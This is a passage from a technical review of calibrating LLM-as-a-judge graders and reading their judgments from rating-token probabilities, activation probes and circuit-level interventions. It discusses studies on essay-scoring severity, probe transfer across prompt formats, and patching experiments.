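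Quantile matching uses only the distributions of the grader's ratings and the human ratings, not which human rating belongs to which answer. A grader that rated answers at random could therefore match the human distribution perfectly. Quantile matching also can't reverse the order of two answers, although it can merge neighboring ratings into a tie. In the study, the median rank correlation with people, pooled over all the methods, was 0.494 both before and after calibration.

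Subasic and colleagues found that no method reached their target error on BiGGen Bench, and they blame its rubrics, which change from task to task. But they based the target on the average error over all five datasets, so calibration could have helped on BiGGen Bench without reaching it. Bridge improved predictions on the same benchmark.

Methods that use only the grader's replies cannot correct the length bias in the opening example. The long answer has the higher latent score, and a correction that preserves order will still rank it higher.

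| Method | Order of answers | Distribution of human ratings | Size of differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge with features | Can change it | Predicts it for each answer | Estimates a human latent scale, assuming logistic noise |
| Human-anchored Rasch scale | Keeps the human order for shared items | Not its aim | Keeps human spacing, if severity is constant |
| CORDIAL | Keeps it when one reading is higher at every level | Predicts it for each answer | Does not recover a latent scale |
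| Quantile matching | Keeps it, but can create ties | Matches it overall | Does not preserve it |

### Severity in essay scoring

How much calibration matters depends on how the scores are used. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, tested twelve graders on 977 Portuguese practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam, which is scored from 0 to 1,000. Sunkavalli pre-registered the study, fixing the main hypotheses and decision rules before collecting the data.

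The graders' average scores ranged from 30 points above the human average, for Llama 3.3 70B, to 189 points below it, for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but their correlations with the human scores were all between 0.47 and 0.56. Correlation is unaffected by a constant difference in severity, so it couldn't show the 219-point spread. On a set of English essays, the graders' averages differed by 15 to 33 percent of the scale, while two trained people differed by about 1 percent.

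A grader's severity matters a lot when a score decides whether a student passes. At a pass mark of 600, the severe grader Nova Lite wrongly failed 56 percent of essays. Sunkavalli then used 100 human-scored essays to estimate Nova Lite's average error and subtracted it from the grader's scores. Wrongful fails dropped to 10 percent, but wrongful passes rose from 1 to 16 percent, so about a quarter of essays still got the wrong result. Shifting every score by the same amount can't correct a grader's disagreements with people about individual essays.

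Averaged over the graders, this adjustment reduced the typical error from 191 points to 160. Rescaling the spread of the scores as well reduced it to 154. Quantile matching did worse, at 178. One likely reason is that the exam totals have 26 possible levels, so 100 essays leave few observations for each level, whereas Subasic and colleagues used five-point scales.

Calibration must also be repeated when a provider updates a model. Scores on the same essays fell by 133 points between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, which a school could mistake for a decline in its students' writing. Sunkavalli found that rescoring 20 fixed essays would usually detect four of the five version changes in the study, but detecting the smallest, a 19-point shift, would take about 100 essays.

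Sunkavalli's study did not show that severity changes which grader looks best. It ranked the graders by weighted kappa, which measures agreement with human scores and penalizes large disagreements more than small ones. Unlike correlation, weighted kappa is sensitive to severity. The study estimated each grader's severity on half of the essays, removed it from the scores on the other half, and compared the rankings before and after. Sixteen pairs of graders changed places, but the largest reversal was 0.029, far below the 0.107 needed to rule out chance across all 66 pairs.

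This is weak evidence that severity does not change the ranking. Before the adjustment, the five best graders had kappas between 0.336 and 0.367, which were too close for the test to confirm a reversal among them even if severity had caused one.

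## Reading the judgment from token probabilities and activations

Most corrections for a grader's bias or severity start from its replies. If two answers both get a 4, no mapping of the ratings can show which one the grader prefers. An analyst with more access can use the probabilities the model gives to each possible reply, or the activations from which it computes those probabilities. Each earlier stage of the computation gives finer scores but makes it harder to tell whether those scores still reflect the grader's judgment.

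### Expected scores

An expected score needs only the probabilities of the rating tokens. The analyst asks for a number and nothing else, reads the probabilities for the first token of the reply, rescales those of the permitted ratings so that they sum to 1, and computes

expected score = Σ *k* × P(rating = *k*).

This takes no labels, and there is no layer to choose because the probabilities are the model's final output.

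*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared the expected and most likely replies of four graders. The expected reply agreed with the preferred answer more often in 92 of 120 combinations of grader, format, prompt and dataset. Much of this advantage comes from pairs whose most likely scores tie. On RewardBench, a set of answer pairs with known preferences, GPT-4o's most likely scores on a 1–9 scale tied for 17 percent of pairs, and the expected score picked the better answer in 72 percent of those. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 35 and 69 percent. On a 99-point scale, the most likely scores still tied for 20 percent of pairs with GPT-4o and 24 percent with Llama-3.1-8B.

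Expected scores are much less useful when the grader writes out its reasoning first, because the reasoning usually settles on one rating before the model outputs the number. For GPT-4o, the standard deviation of the rating distribution was 10 percent of the scale without reasoning and 4 percent with it. On RewardBench, dropping the reasoning raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 73 to 79 percent using expected scores, but only from 70 to 72 percent using the most likely scores.

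An expected score still depends on the format, because the format determines the categories that are averaged. Under the ordinal probit model, the expected score rises with the latent score at a rate that depends on the thresholds. Suppose two answers have latent scores of −1.6 and −0.6, and two others have 0.4 and 1.4, so the gap in each pair is 1. With the rating thresholds used earlier (−1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5), the expected ratings differ by 0.8 in the first pair and 0.9 in the second. With the yes/no threshold of 0.8, the probability of "Yes" differs by 7 percentage points in the first pair and 38 in the second. Both formats put the four answers in the same order, but the two gaps are nearly equal in expected ratings, while the second is about five times the first in "Yes" probabilities. Recovering the equal latent gaps requires estimating the thresholds by fitting a threshold model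 to the probabilities.

An analyst can easily remove part of the dependence by replacing the average with the probability that a rating drawn for the first answer is higher than one drawn for the second, minus the probability that it is lower. This uses only the order of the categories, so renumbering them in the same order doesn't change the result, although the result still depends on where the thresholds fall. Wang and colleagues found this method almost as accurate as averaging, with 87.8 percent versus 88.0 for GPT-4o and 78.9 versus 79.3 for Llama-3.1-8B.

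Using expected replies also doesn't make the formats equally good. Without written reasoning, Prometheus-2-7B, a model fine-tuned for grading, agreed with 82 percent of human preferences on MT-Bench when it rated each answer and 33 percent when it chose between the two answers.

### The probability of "yes"

For a yes/no format, the corresponding score is the probability that the first token of the reply is "yes", which also needs no labels. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach and colleagues asked graders whether an answer was good and told them to output exactly one token.

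The usual problem with token probabilities is saturation. In tests by Girrbach and colleagues, most of the probabilities were close to 0 or 1, which barely affects the ranking of answers but hides how far apart they are. Shifting and rescaling the scores, which they point out preserves the order, does not fix saturation because it also preserves the relative sizes of the gaps. Taking the log-odds would be more useful, because in a logistic yes/no model, equal gaps in the latent score become equal gaps in the log-odds.

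### Probes trained on labels

A probe reads the activations themselves. In a language model, each layer adds its output to a running list of numbers for every token, called the residual stream. Girrbach and colleagues record this list, *z*, at the position where the grader is about to write its rating, and compute

score = *w* · *z* + *b*.

They fit the weights *w* and the constant *b* by logistic regression on answers labeled good or bad, without changing the grader. One set of labels came from the Tülu preference mixture, a public dataset in which GPT-4 had picked the better of two answers. For the other set, they skipped annotation and labeled answers from strong models good and answers from weak models bad. A probe trained on those labels could therefore succeed by detecting the strong models' style.

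The table compares probes trained on the Tülu labels with the other read-outs. Each cell has three numbers: the share of answer pairs ordered correctly, averaged over ten benchmarks; the average correlation with reference ratings of single answers; and the rank correlation with GPT-5-mini's ranking of 22 answers to the same prompt.

| Grader | Written 1–10 rating | Expected score, 0–10 | Probability of "yes" | Probe |
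|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 0.74 / 0.59 / 0.38 | 0.80 / 0.59 / 0.42 | 0.76 / 0.52 / 0.39 | 0.80 / 0.46 / 0.43 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.74 / 0.53 / 0.40 | 0.64 / 0.29 / −0.15 | 0.78 / 0.46 / 0.41 | 0.78 / 0.48 / 0.46 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.76 / 0.61 / 0.30 | 0.80 / 0.60 / 0.45 | 0.75 / 0.53 / 0.31 | Not tested |
| Selene-1 70B | 0.78 / 0.63 / 0.40 | 0.82 / 0.64 / 0.48 | 0.74 / 0.52 / 0.35 | Not tested |
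| Prometheus-2 7B | 0.66 / 0.36 / 0.25 | Failed | 0.07 / 0.03 / −0.05 | 0.73 / 0.40 / 0.36 |

Expected scores did best for three of the five graders. Some of their lead over written ratings may come from the prompt, because the written ratings followed a paragraph of feedback and the expected scores did not. Both probability methods failed for Prometheus because it did not follow prompts that asked for a single token. A probe on its activations still worked, which is an advantage for graders that do not follow reply instructions.

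Qwen3 14B's expected scores are probably poor because Qwen models split numbers into single digits. A 10 begins with the token "1", so a formula that uses only next-token probabilities counts a perfect score as a 1. Girrbach and colleagues attribute the poor scores to badly calibrated probabilities, but digit splitting is a simpler explanation. It would also explain why all three Qwen graders in the study did badly on the 0–10 scale, and why the expected scores of Qwen3 32B ordered fewer than half the pairs correctly on five of the ten benchmarks. A 0–9 scale avoids the problem.

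The probes' results on individual benchmarks need checking. As printed, Qwen3 14B's probe ordered 90 percent of pairs correctly on JudgeBench, a hard benchmark, but only 68 percent on UltraFeedback. The same grader's probability of "yes" ordered 69 percent correctly on JudgeBench and 78 percent on UltraFeedback. The study's 1–5 ratings show the same odd pattern as the probe, but the 1–10 ratings do not. The columns may be in a different order for the rows with this pattern, which would not affect the averages in the table.

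For both Phi-4 and Qwen3, probe scores for single answers correlated less with the reference ratings than written ratings did. Girrbach and colleagues suggest that training on good/bad labels pushes probe scores toward the extremes, which lowers the linear correlation.

The third number in each cell is the study's test for best-of-N selection, in which a system generates several answers and keeps the one with the highest score. It measures agreement on the whole ranking, so it doesn't show how good the chosen answer would be. Probes trained on the Tülu labels scored higher on this test than probes trained on strong and weak models' answers (0.46 against 0.37 for Qwen3), but the test prompts also came from Tülu.

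Girrbach and colleagues also tried routing, sending each prompt to the model likely to answer it best. They had Phi-4 score the answers of 16 small models to 200,000 prompts, then predicted each model's score on a prompt from its scores on the 50 most similar prompts. Similarity was only weakly informative, and the routers did no better than always using the best single model. This result is stronger evidence that prompt similarity is a limited predictor than that the scores are flawed.

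### Probes from contrasting prompts

Maiya, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Preference Extraction In LLMs By Identifying Latent Knowledge Through Classifying Probes*, developed a method that can work without labels. They show the grader two summaries, for example, and write the reply for it, once as "the more coherent summary is Choice 1" and once with "Choice 2". The recipe has four steps:

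1. Record the activations at the final token ("1" or "2"), after the last layer.
2. Subtract the average activation for "1" from every "1" and the average for "2" from every "2", which removes what merely distinguishes the two words.
3. Subtract the second vector from the first for each pair of summaries, so that whatever the two prompts share cancels out.
4. Find a direction in these differences, either by logistic regression on human labels or, without labels, by taking the direction along which the differences vary most (the first principal component).

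The version without labels assumes that the largest variation comes from whether the stated choice agrees with the model's judgment. Another salient contrast could account for more of the variation, and Maiya and colleagues warn that telling a model to play a role, such as a smart professor, can change what a probe finds. A principal component also has no built-in sign, so someone has to decide which end means "Choice 1 is better".

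The tested models had 0.5 to 123 billion parameters. On average across text-quality and common-sense tasks, the unlabeled probes beat prompting for every model except the smallest. Labeled probes, trained on 5,000 examples, did better still. They also beat Gemma 2 models fine-tuned on the same number of examples.

The choice of layer matters more for probes trained without labels. Labeled probes improved gradually and reached nearly full accuracy 40 to 50 percent of the way through the network. Unlabeled probes stayed near 0.5 and then jumped to about 0.8 on the F1 score, which combines the share of positive predictions that are right with the share of positive cases found. The jump came at an earlier point in larger models. The last layer worked well for both kinds of probe.

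Maiya and colleagues trained probes on ordinary pairs from LLMBar, a benchmark of instruction-following, and tested them on pairs designed to fool graders. With Llama 3.1 70B, both kinds of probe lost less accuracy than prompting on all but one of the adversarial subsets.

### Probes on misleading pairs

Activations should be most useful where the graders' verdicts are often wrong. In *Opening LLM Judges*, Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) studied 64 open-weight models, focusing on the adversarial part of LLMBar, in which the worse answer looks better on the surface. Fifty graders compared each pair in both orders. Averaged over the two orders, their verdicts agreed with the human labels 45.6 percent of the time, below the 50 percent expected by chance. On the easy part of the benchmark, the same graders had a median accuracy of 89 percent.

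Mukherjee and Sitaram recorded the residual stream just before the grader gave its verdict, and combined the recordings from both orders of each pair to cancel position bias. They then trained two kinds of probe on human labels. The smaller one passes each layer's activations through the model's own output step, as if that layer were the last, and fits one weight to each layer's provisional verdict. For a 40-layer grader, it has 41 parameters. The larger one compresses the activations into 48 numbers and fits a weight to each. On pairs left out of training, the smaller probe agreed with people 75.8 percent of the time and the larger one 84.6 percent.

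Length could explain much of this, since always choosing the shorter answer would be right 79.9 percent of the time. To remove such cues, Mukherjee and Sitaram regressed nine surface features, including length, position and formatting, out of the activations before training probes on them. The large probe was still right 68.6 percent of the time, compared with 50.7 percent when they shuffled the labels. On a subset of pairs balanced for length, a probe was right 68.4 percent of the time and the verdicts were right 48.2 percent of the time. The large probe therefore kept a little over half of its margin over chance after the measured features were removed.

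The gains were much smaller on most other benchmarks. The table gives the average agreement with human labels for the same 50 graders. "Length alone" is the accuracy of a classifier that uses only answer lengths.

| Benchmark | Length alone | Verdict, one order | Verdict, both orders | Small probe | Large probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 96% | 62.0% | 68.4% | 84.0% | 90.7% |
| LLMBar, adversarial | 80% | 48.3% | 45.6% | 75.8% | 84.6% |
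| RewardBench, easy | 77% | 69.0% | 81.5% | 86.8% | 87.9% |
| MT-Bench | 62% | 62.6% | 69.7% | 73.9% | 75.6% |
| Chatbot Arena | 59% | 56.6% | 61.6% | 62.3% | 63.1% |
| JudgeBench | 52% | 51.6% | 54.5% | 54.0% | 54.8% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 51% | 56.4% | 60.8% | 62.2% | 64.7% |
| HH-RLHF | 49% | 55.1% | 58.2% | 56.3% | 55.5% |

Mukherjee and Sitaram emphasize the gain over a verdict from one order, which averages 12 points for the small probe. But anyone with access to the grader can ask in both orders for free. The small probe gains 0.8 points over that baseline and the large one 1.8, averaged over the five benchmarks where length least predicts the label.

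The small probe gains more on benchmarks where length predicts the labels better, with a rank correlation of 0.90 across all eight. Mukherjee and Sitaram therefore suggest probing when length alone reaches about 75 percent. We would also expect this pattern if much of the probes' gain came from length, and on RewardBench 2, length alone beats both probes.

They also predicted that probes would not help when a grader scores one answer at a time against a rubric, since the grader can't then favor one answer over another for its length or position. This was tested on two sets of human-scored answers in Indian languages, each with only 80 scores. On Samiksha, the average correlation with the human scores was −0.006 for the graders' scores and 0.017 for the probes' scores. On Pariksha, the correlations were 0.013 and −0.053. The probes did not seem to help, as predicted, but the graders showed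 no sign of agreeing with people, so the results don't show whether a probe would help a grader that does this kind of task reasonably well.

#### Abstaining and training on the probe's labels

A probe's confidence can show when to leave a case to a person. Mukherjee and Sitaram summarized accuracy over all possible cutoffs for abstaining in a single score. On the adversarial LLMBar pairs, the score was 0.82 with the probe's confidence and 0.43 with the grader's own, which was highest in many of the cases the grader got wrong. On RewardBench 2, the scores were 0.92 with the probe and 0.74 with the grader. The probe had no advantage on JudgeBench and did slightly worse than the grader on HH-RLHF.

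They built three preference-training sets by labeling pairs of answers with the grader's verdicts, a probe's predictions or human judgments. They then trained small models on each set by direct preference optimization, which makes a model more likely to produce the preferred answer in each pair. On LLMBar, a 1.5-billion-parameter model agreed with 46 percent of held-out human labels when trained on the verdicts, 79 percent when trained on the probe's labels and 83 percent when trained on human labels. For a 3-billion-parameter model, the figures were 63, 78 and 86 percent. On RewardBench 2, the probe's labels helped by only 1 to 3 points.

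These percentages measure how well the trained models tell good answers from bad ones in the same benchmark, not the quality of what the models write. A model could do well on LLMBar by learning to prefer short answers, and the study has no comparison with labels based on length alone.

The probe also needs its own human labels, which could instead be used to fine-tune the grader. With 256 labels, probes were right 63 percent of the time and graders fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, were right 72 percent of the time, compared with 55 percent for the graders' verdicts. These figures are averages over four graders and three benchmarks. In a test with 3,349 labels and one larger grader, the probe was right 75 percent of the time and the fully fine-tuned grader 66 percent, but Mukherjee and Sitaram had used a standard fine-tuning recipe without adjusting it.

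### Whose judgment a probe reads

Mukherjee and Sitaram distinguish between information that a probe can decode, activations that affect the verdict, and information the grader actually used. Their evidence covers only the first two, so they do not claim that the graders knew the right answer and failed to say it.

The grader described earlier favors length so strongly that it prefers a long answer with a quality of 0.4 to a short one with a quality of 1.0. If its activations represent quality and length separately, a probe trained on human labels that follow quality will put all its weight on quality and recover both values. The probe then ranks the answers correctly, but its ranking doesn't reflect the grader's own preference. The grader's activations contained the information needed for a better judgment, but the grader gave too much weight to length when combining it.

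This hardly matters for predicting human preferences, but it matters a great deal for recovering the score behind the grader's replies, because the probe measures something other than that score.

Several results suggest that probes trained on human labels partly learn the labels. When Mukherjee and Sitaram applied a probe trained on LLMBar to RewardBench 2, it did 29 points worse than the verdicts. Probes tested on a benchmark they weren't trained on beat the verdicts on only one of eight benchmarks, though a version pooled over several datasets gained about 3 points. A probe that had found the grader's own opinion should have transferred better.

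Maiya and colleagues found a similar contrast in Llama 3.1 70B between probes trained with and without labels. The unlabeled probes from six datasets pointed in nearly the same direction, apart from sign, and when tested on another dataset, they performed about equally well whichever dataset they were trained on. The labeled probes pointed in nearly unrelated directions and mostly transferred less well. For instance, a labeled probe trained to order events in stories had an F1 score of 0.58 on summaries, compared with 0.76 for its unlabeled counterpart. The unlabeled direction is therefore the better candidate for a general signal of judgment.

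The signal a probe reads may play no part in the grader's verdict. When Maiya and colleagues removed a probe's direction from the last token's activations at every layer, the grader's F1 score on MT-Bench changed by at most 0.03, and the largest changes were improvements. The model may also encode the same information in other directions, or the probe may detect the model's response to a choice already written in the prompt, which may differ from how the model makes that choice.

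The remedy is to train the probe on the grader's own behavior. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) did this for position bias, training probes to predict whether a grader would change its verdict when the two answers swapped places, which requires no human labels. Probes fitted on 534 pairs from JudgeBench also worked on MT-Bench, with AUROCs of 0.69 to 0.85 for four graders. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. To recover a latent score in the same way, an analyst could fit a threshold model to the grader's replies in several formats and train the probe to predict the resulting scores.

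### Training in one format and testing in another

A direct test of format invariance would be to train a probe on activations from one format, freeze it, and apply it to activations from another format on new items. If the grader uses the same internal score in both formats, the frozen probe should do about as well as a probe trained in the second format.

Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace*, ran this test for binary judgments. Four models judged whether answers to exam and trivia questions were correct, mostly answers they had written themselves. The researchers used a simple probe whose direction is the average activation for correct answers minus the average for incorrect ones, taken at the final layer just before the verdict. They fitted it while the models answered "Yes" or "No", then tested it under different instructions.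 They also tried a tuned logistic probe. The table gives AUROCs averaged over 14 combinations of model and dataset.

| Reply requested | Frozen simple probe | Frozen tuned probe | Simple probe after correction | Simple probe trained in this format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" if correct (training format) | 0.815 | 0.824 | 0.818 | 0.815 |
| "A" if correct, "B" if not | 0.798 | 0.774 | 0.808 | 0.804 |
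| "B" if correct, "A" if not | 0.792 | 0.756 | 0.805 | 0.801 |
| A full sentence | 0.807 | 0.776 | 0.806 | 0.809 |
| "Yes" if incorrect | 0.650 | 0.732 | 0.802 | 0.805 |
| "No" if correct, "Yes" if not | 0.640 | 0.706 | 0.781 | 0.805 |

When only the symbols changed, the simple probe lost almost no accuracy. The tuned probe was slightly better than the simple one in its own format but worse with the new symbols, so choosing a probe by its accuracy in its training format can mislead. When the meaning of "Yes" or "No" was reversed, the simple probe failed badly, even though a probe trained on the reversed format could still recover the judgment.

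To correct this, Jang and colleagues compared each model's activations for the same item under different instructions. Because the item stays fixed, the differences reflect the instructions. They collected the main directions of these differences, typically eight, in a matrix *E* and removed them from the probe's direction *w*:

corrected direction = (*I* − *EEᵀ*)*w*,

where *I* is the identity matrix. Finding *E* takes no labels, although the original probe does. The corrected probe nearly matched probes trained in each format, including the two reversed formats in the last rows, which had played no part in finding *E* for this task. It worked on two other tasks as well. When the question was negated, the correction raised the AUROC from 0.50 to 0.83 for judging whether one statement follows from another, and from 0.48 to 0.89 for judging whether a response is safe.

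Jang and colleagues also trained the probe on the models' own "Yes" and "No" verdicts instead of the correct answers. They then looked at items where negating the question had led a model to express the opposite judgment. The corrected probe predicted the original verdict from the activations under the negated question, with an AUROC of 0.95. This is better evidence that a judgment persists across instructions than agreement with human or benchmark labels would be.

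However, a probe can pass a transfer test without detecting the grader's judgment. The answer's text is the same in both formats, so a probe that only detects its length would transfer perfectly. In Jang and colleagues' data, a probe fitted to the activations at the end of the proposed answer, before the model had seen any question about correctness, reached 0.74, compared with 0.82 just before the verdict. About three quarters of the signal above chance was therefore already present at the earlier point. A thorough test would subtract what a probe can learn from the text or from these early activations, and check whether the remainder predicts the grader's replies in the second format.

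The AUROC is also a weak standard for invariance. It stays the same if one format shifts or stretches every score, and two formats can have equal AUROCs while ordering many items differently. An analyst can test invariance more directly by plotting each item's score in one format against its score in the other. If the items keep the same order, the formats meet the weakest meaning of invariance. If the points fall on a single curve for all prompts, they meet the second, and if they fall on a straight line, they meet the strongest.

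No study appears to have tested whether probes transfer between the formats that matter most in grading, by training on 1–5 ratings and testing on yes/no verdicts or comparisons. Girrbach and colleagues extracted activations with four prompts, including a 0–10 rating and a yes/no question, but did not report training on one and testing on another. Feldhus and colleagues did move activations between rating and classification formats, to see whether the verdict changed to match.

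## Causal evidence on where format effects arise

A probe that works in two formats may still read a signal that doesn't affect the grader's verdict. Suppose one number inside the grader, *u*, equals its judgment plus noise, and a second number, *v*, equals the same noise alone. The verdict depends only on *u*. The best linear probe of the judgment is *u* − *v*, because subtracting *v* cancels the noise. This probe gives *v* as much weight as *u*, even though changing *v* has no effect on the verdict.

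*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) states this more generally. If Δμ is the difference between the average activations of two classes, and Σ is the covariance within a class, the best probe points along Σ⁻¹Δμ, while the classes differ along Δμ. These directions can differ greatly in practice. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) split a probe for true and false statements into smaller features. Removing features chosen partly for how active they were changed the model's behavior in 17.6 percent of cases, nearly three times as often as removing the features closest to the probe's direction.

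### Patching, ablation and steering

Researchers test whether a grader uses a signal by changing the signal and observing the reply. One way to do this is patching, which copies activations from one run of the model into another. Suppose the expected rating is 4.6 for a grammatical sentence and 1.4 for an ungrammatical one. If copying one component's activations from the first run into the second raises the second rating to 3.0, the patch recovers (3.0 − 1.4) / (4.6 − 1.4), or half, of the gap.

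Ablation removes a component's contribution, often by setting its output to zero, and so tests whether the judgment survives without it. Steering adds a chosen vector *v* to the activations *h*:

new activations = *h* + α*v*.

If the rating rises smoothly with α, and random vectors of the same length do not raise it, the direction *v* can influence the rating.

All three methods show what can change a verdict, which may differ from what determines it in ordinary use. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) found that common interventions often put a model into states that ordinary inputs do not produce. Such a state can activate a normally inactive pathway and still lead to the expected answer.

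In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted silent pathways in four language models to see whether interventions would find them. One method they tested, distributed alignment search, trains a direction so that swapping the value along it between two runs changes the answer. When the models had to choose between "he" and "she", 81 to 100 percent of this method's successes depended mainly on the planted pathways, except where the pathways were designed to keep every unit within its normal range. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, almost no successes showed signs of relying on unusual activity. In unmodified Qwen2.5-7B, about 30 percent of the successes showed such signs when a restricted version of the search was tested on subject–verb agreement.

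The effect of a patch also depends on how it interacts with the rest of the model. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) prove that this interaction grows with the distance between the original and patched activations. Patching from a rating prompt into a yes/no prompt can change both the item and the format, so the effect is harder to interpret than when both prompts use the same format.

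### Tracing the circuits

Feldhus and colleagues used all three methods on five open models: Gemma-3 (12 and 27 billion parameters), Qwen2.5 (7 and 14 billion), and Llama-3.1-8B. The models judged whether a sentence is grammatical, whether one statement follows from another, how similar two sentences are, how helpful a response is, and how positive a review is.

For each task, the researchers paired items that deserved opposite ratings and had the same number of tokens. They then looked for the connections between the model's components that accounted for the difference in expected rating. A component is either an attention head, which moves information between tokens, or a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. Testing every connection by patching would take too long, since Gemma-3-12B has about 1.46 million candidates for the grammar task alone. The study instead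 estimated the effect of each connection as

effect ≈ (change in the sender's activity between the two items) · (sensitivity of the expected rating at the receiver).

It then checked the estimates by restoring the top-ranked connections in a run on the opposite item. In 21 of the 25 combinations of model and task, restoring at most 200 connections recovered nearly all of the rating gap for the median pair. The four exceptions were Gemma-3-12B on helpfulness and reviews, and Llama on reviews and on whether one statement follows from another. Restoring random connections recovered almost none of the gap.

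In Gemma-3-27B, restoring five connections in the deepest layers was enough for helpfulness. Restoring connections so close to the output may just carry over a rating the model has already computed. The recovery result therefore shows which connections are enough to transmit a rating, but it doesn't show that the model computes the rating there.

Feldhus and colleagues then traced a second circuit for each task, using a classification prompt such as "Is this sentence grammatically acceptable?" They call the part common to the two circuits the Latent Evaluator and the remaining parts Task Formatters. They propose that the Task Formatters convert the shared judgment into a number or a label.

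The details fit this two-stage picture less well. For grammar in Gemma-3-12B, the three shared attention heads are in the last three layers (45 to 47), and they mainly pass information from the question to the position of the reply. Heads specific to the rating or classification format appear as early as layer 6. Four of the nine heads listed as rating-specific for grammar are also listed as shared for sentence similarity, so a head's role depends on the task. It also depends on how many connections each circuit keeps. The shared part of the grammar circuits grows from 28 components when each circuit keeps its top 50 connections to 177 when it keeps 1,000.

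Some sharing is also inevitable because these models process text from left to right. If a rating prompt and a yes/no prompt start with the same sentence, the activations on that sentence are identical, since they can't depend on the question that follows. Feldhus and colleagues place much of the Latent Evaluator in middle-layer MLPs at such content tokens. This part may represent what the text says, before the prompt specifies whether to judge its grammar or something else.

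The circuits were fairly stable in other respects. Rewording the instruction changed them about as much as using a different half of the data. A closely related tracing method produced circuits whose components overlapped with those of the original circuits by 54 percent on average. A less similar method, which the researchers could run on only ten pairs, produced circuits that had 16 to 31 percent of components and only 2 to 3 percent of connections in common with the originals.

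### What ablation adds

If the Latent Evaluator is specialized for judging, removing it should damage judgments more than other abilities. Feldhus and colleagues zeroed the output of the Latent Evaluator and tested the models' knowledge, then repeated the test with random sets of components of the same size and type. In Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy on clinical questions fell from 78 to 48 percent when the Latent Evaluator was removed, and to 20 percent when a random set was removed. In Gemma-3-12B, accuracy fell from 79 to 18 percent when the Latent Evaluator was removed, but only to 56 percent when a random set was removed. The researchers therefore describe the evaluator as entangled with knowledge in Gemma-3-12B and as modular in the other four models.

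Calling Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-27B modular is generous, because removing the Latent Evaluator impairs their recall of facts. Without it, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy at completing factual sentences fell from 45 to 5 percent. Removing random sets of components lowered accuracy slightly further, to 3 percent, but those sets could include early layers on which all later processing depends. Gemma-3-27B's accuracy on the same test fell from 59 to 46 percent without the Latent Evaluator and did not fall at all without a random set.

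For judgments, the researchers replaced the circuit's connections one by one with activity from the opposite item. Accuracy held up at first and then collapsed. This shows that the circuit matters for judging, but the researchers don't describe a comparison with random replacements of the same size. To show that the Latent Evaluator is specialized, they would need to run the same kind of ablation, with random controls, for both judgment and knowledge.

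### Moving a judgment from one format to another

The most direct test of whether formats share a score is to move activations between them. Feldhus and colleagues recorded the Latent Evaluator's activations while a model gave an item a high rating, then copied them into a classification prompt about an item the model would otherwise reject. If the activations encode a format-independent judgment, the model should answer "Yes", or "Entailment" when the task is to decide whether one statement follows from another.

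The table gives the percentage of verdicts that flipped. An asterisk marks results from 26 or fewer pairs.

| Model | Grammar | Follows from | Similarity | Reviews | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100* | 99 | 100 | 66 | 100 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25* | 4 | Not reported | 0 | 22* |
| Gemma-3-12B | 15 | 4 | 50 | 0 | 8* |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 92* | 4 | 5 | 31 | 41 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0 | 1 | 97 | 1 | 5* |

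In Qwen2.5-7B, at least 99 percent of verdicts flipped on the three tasks with high rates and enough pairs. Across the other four models, more than half the verdicts flipped in only 2 of 19 combinations, and fewer than a tenth flipped in 11.

Flip rates depend on both the size of the shift and the starting distance from the threshold, because a verdict flips only if the change is large enough to cross it. On similarity, the transfer raised Qwen2.5-14B's average probability of "Yes" from below 0.1 percent to 16 percent. By a rough calculation that assumes normal noise, this is a shift of more than two noise units, yet only 5 percent of verdicts flipped. On the same task, Gemma-3-27B went from 30 to 78 percent, a smaller shift of about 1.3 units, but 97 percent of its verdicts flipped. On grammar, however, Gemma-3-27B's average probability rose only from 8.6 to 9.9 percent, so the transfer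 had almost no effect there even before the threshold was applied.

Feldhus and colleagues attribute the failures to the output stage, which they say responds to transferred activity only when it concentrates probability on few enough labels. Gemma-3-27B's late layers spread probability over three labels when judging whether one statement follows from another, but concentrated it on one when judging similarity. The number of labels in a task can't be the whole explanation, because the transfer flipped 99 percent of Qwen2.5-7B's verdicts in the three-label task but 5 percent or fewer of Gemma-3-27B's in three yes-or-no tasks. For tasks such as judging helpfulness, Feldhus and colleagues suggest that the output stage becomes more selective as models grow.

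The same failures could arise if the judgment is partly format-specific, so that the activity that represents "good" in a rating prompt represents something else in a yes/no prompt. Feldhus and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think their steering results favor the output stage as the source.

A direction computed from grammar ratings raised the expected ratings in a different task, judging whether one statement follows from another, to 4.9 or more in four models and to 4.2 in Gemma-3-12B. Random directions of the same length lowered Gemma-3-12B's ratings in all 20 runs. Both tasks used the rating format, so these tests do not show that the direction is the same in a yes/no format.

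Feldhus and colleagues computed a direction from yes/no prompts about similarity and added it to rating prompts about similarity, but this didn't work. Average expected ratings fell from 2.9 to 2.1 in Qwen2.5-7B and from 3.4 to 2.7 in Gemma-3-12B, stayed almost the same in the two larger models, and rose from 3.0 to 3.5 in Llama. The researchers again attribute this to the output stage, but that stage had responded well to directions computed from other rating prompts. A more natural explanation is that the yes/no direction differed from the rating direction, or that it was added with the wrong strength or at the wrong tokens.

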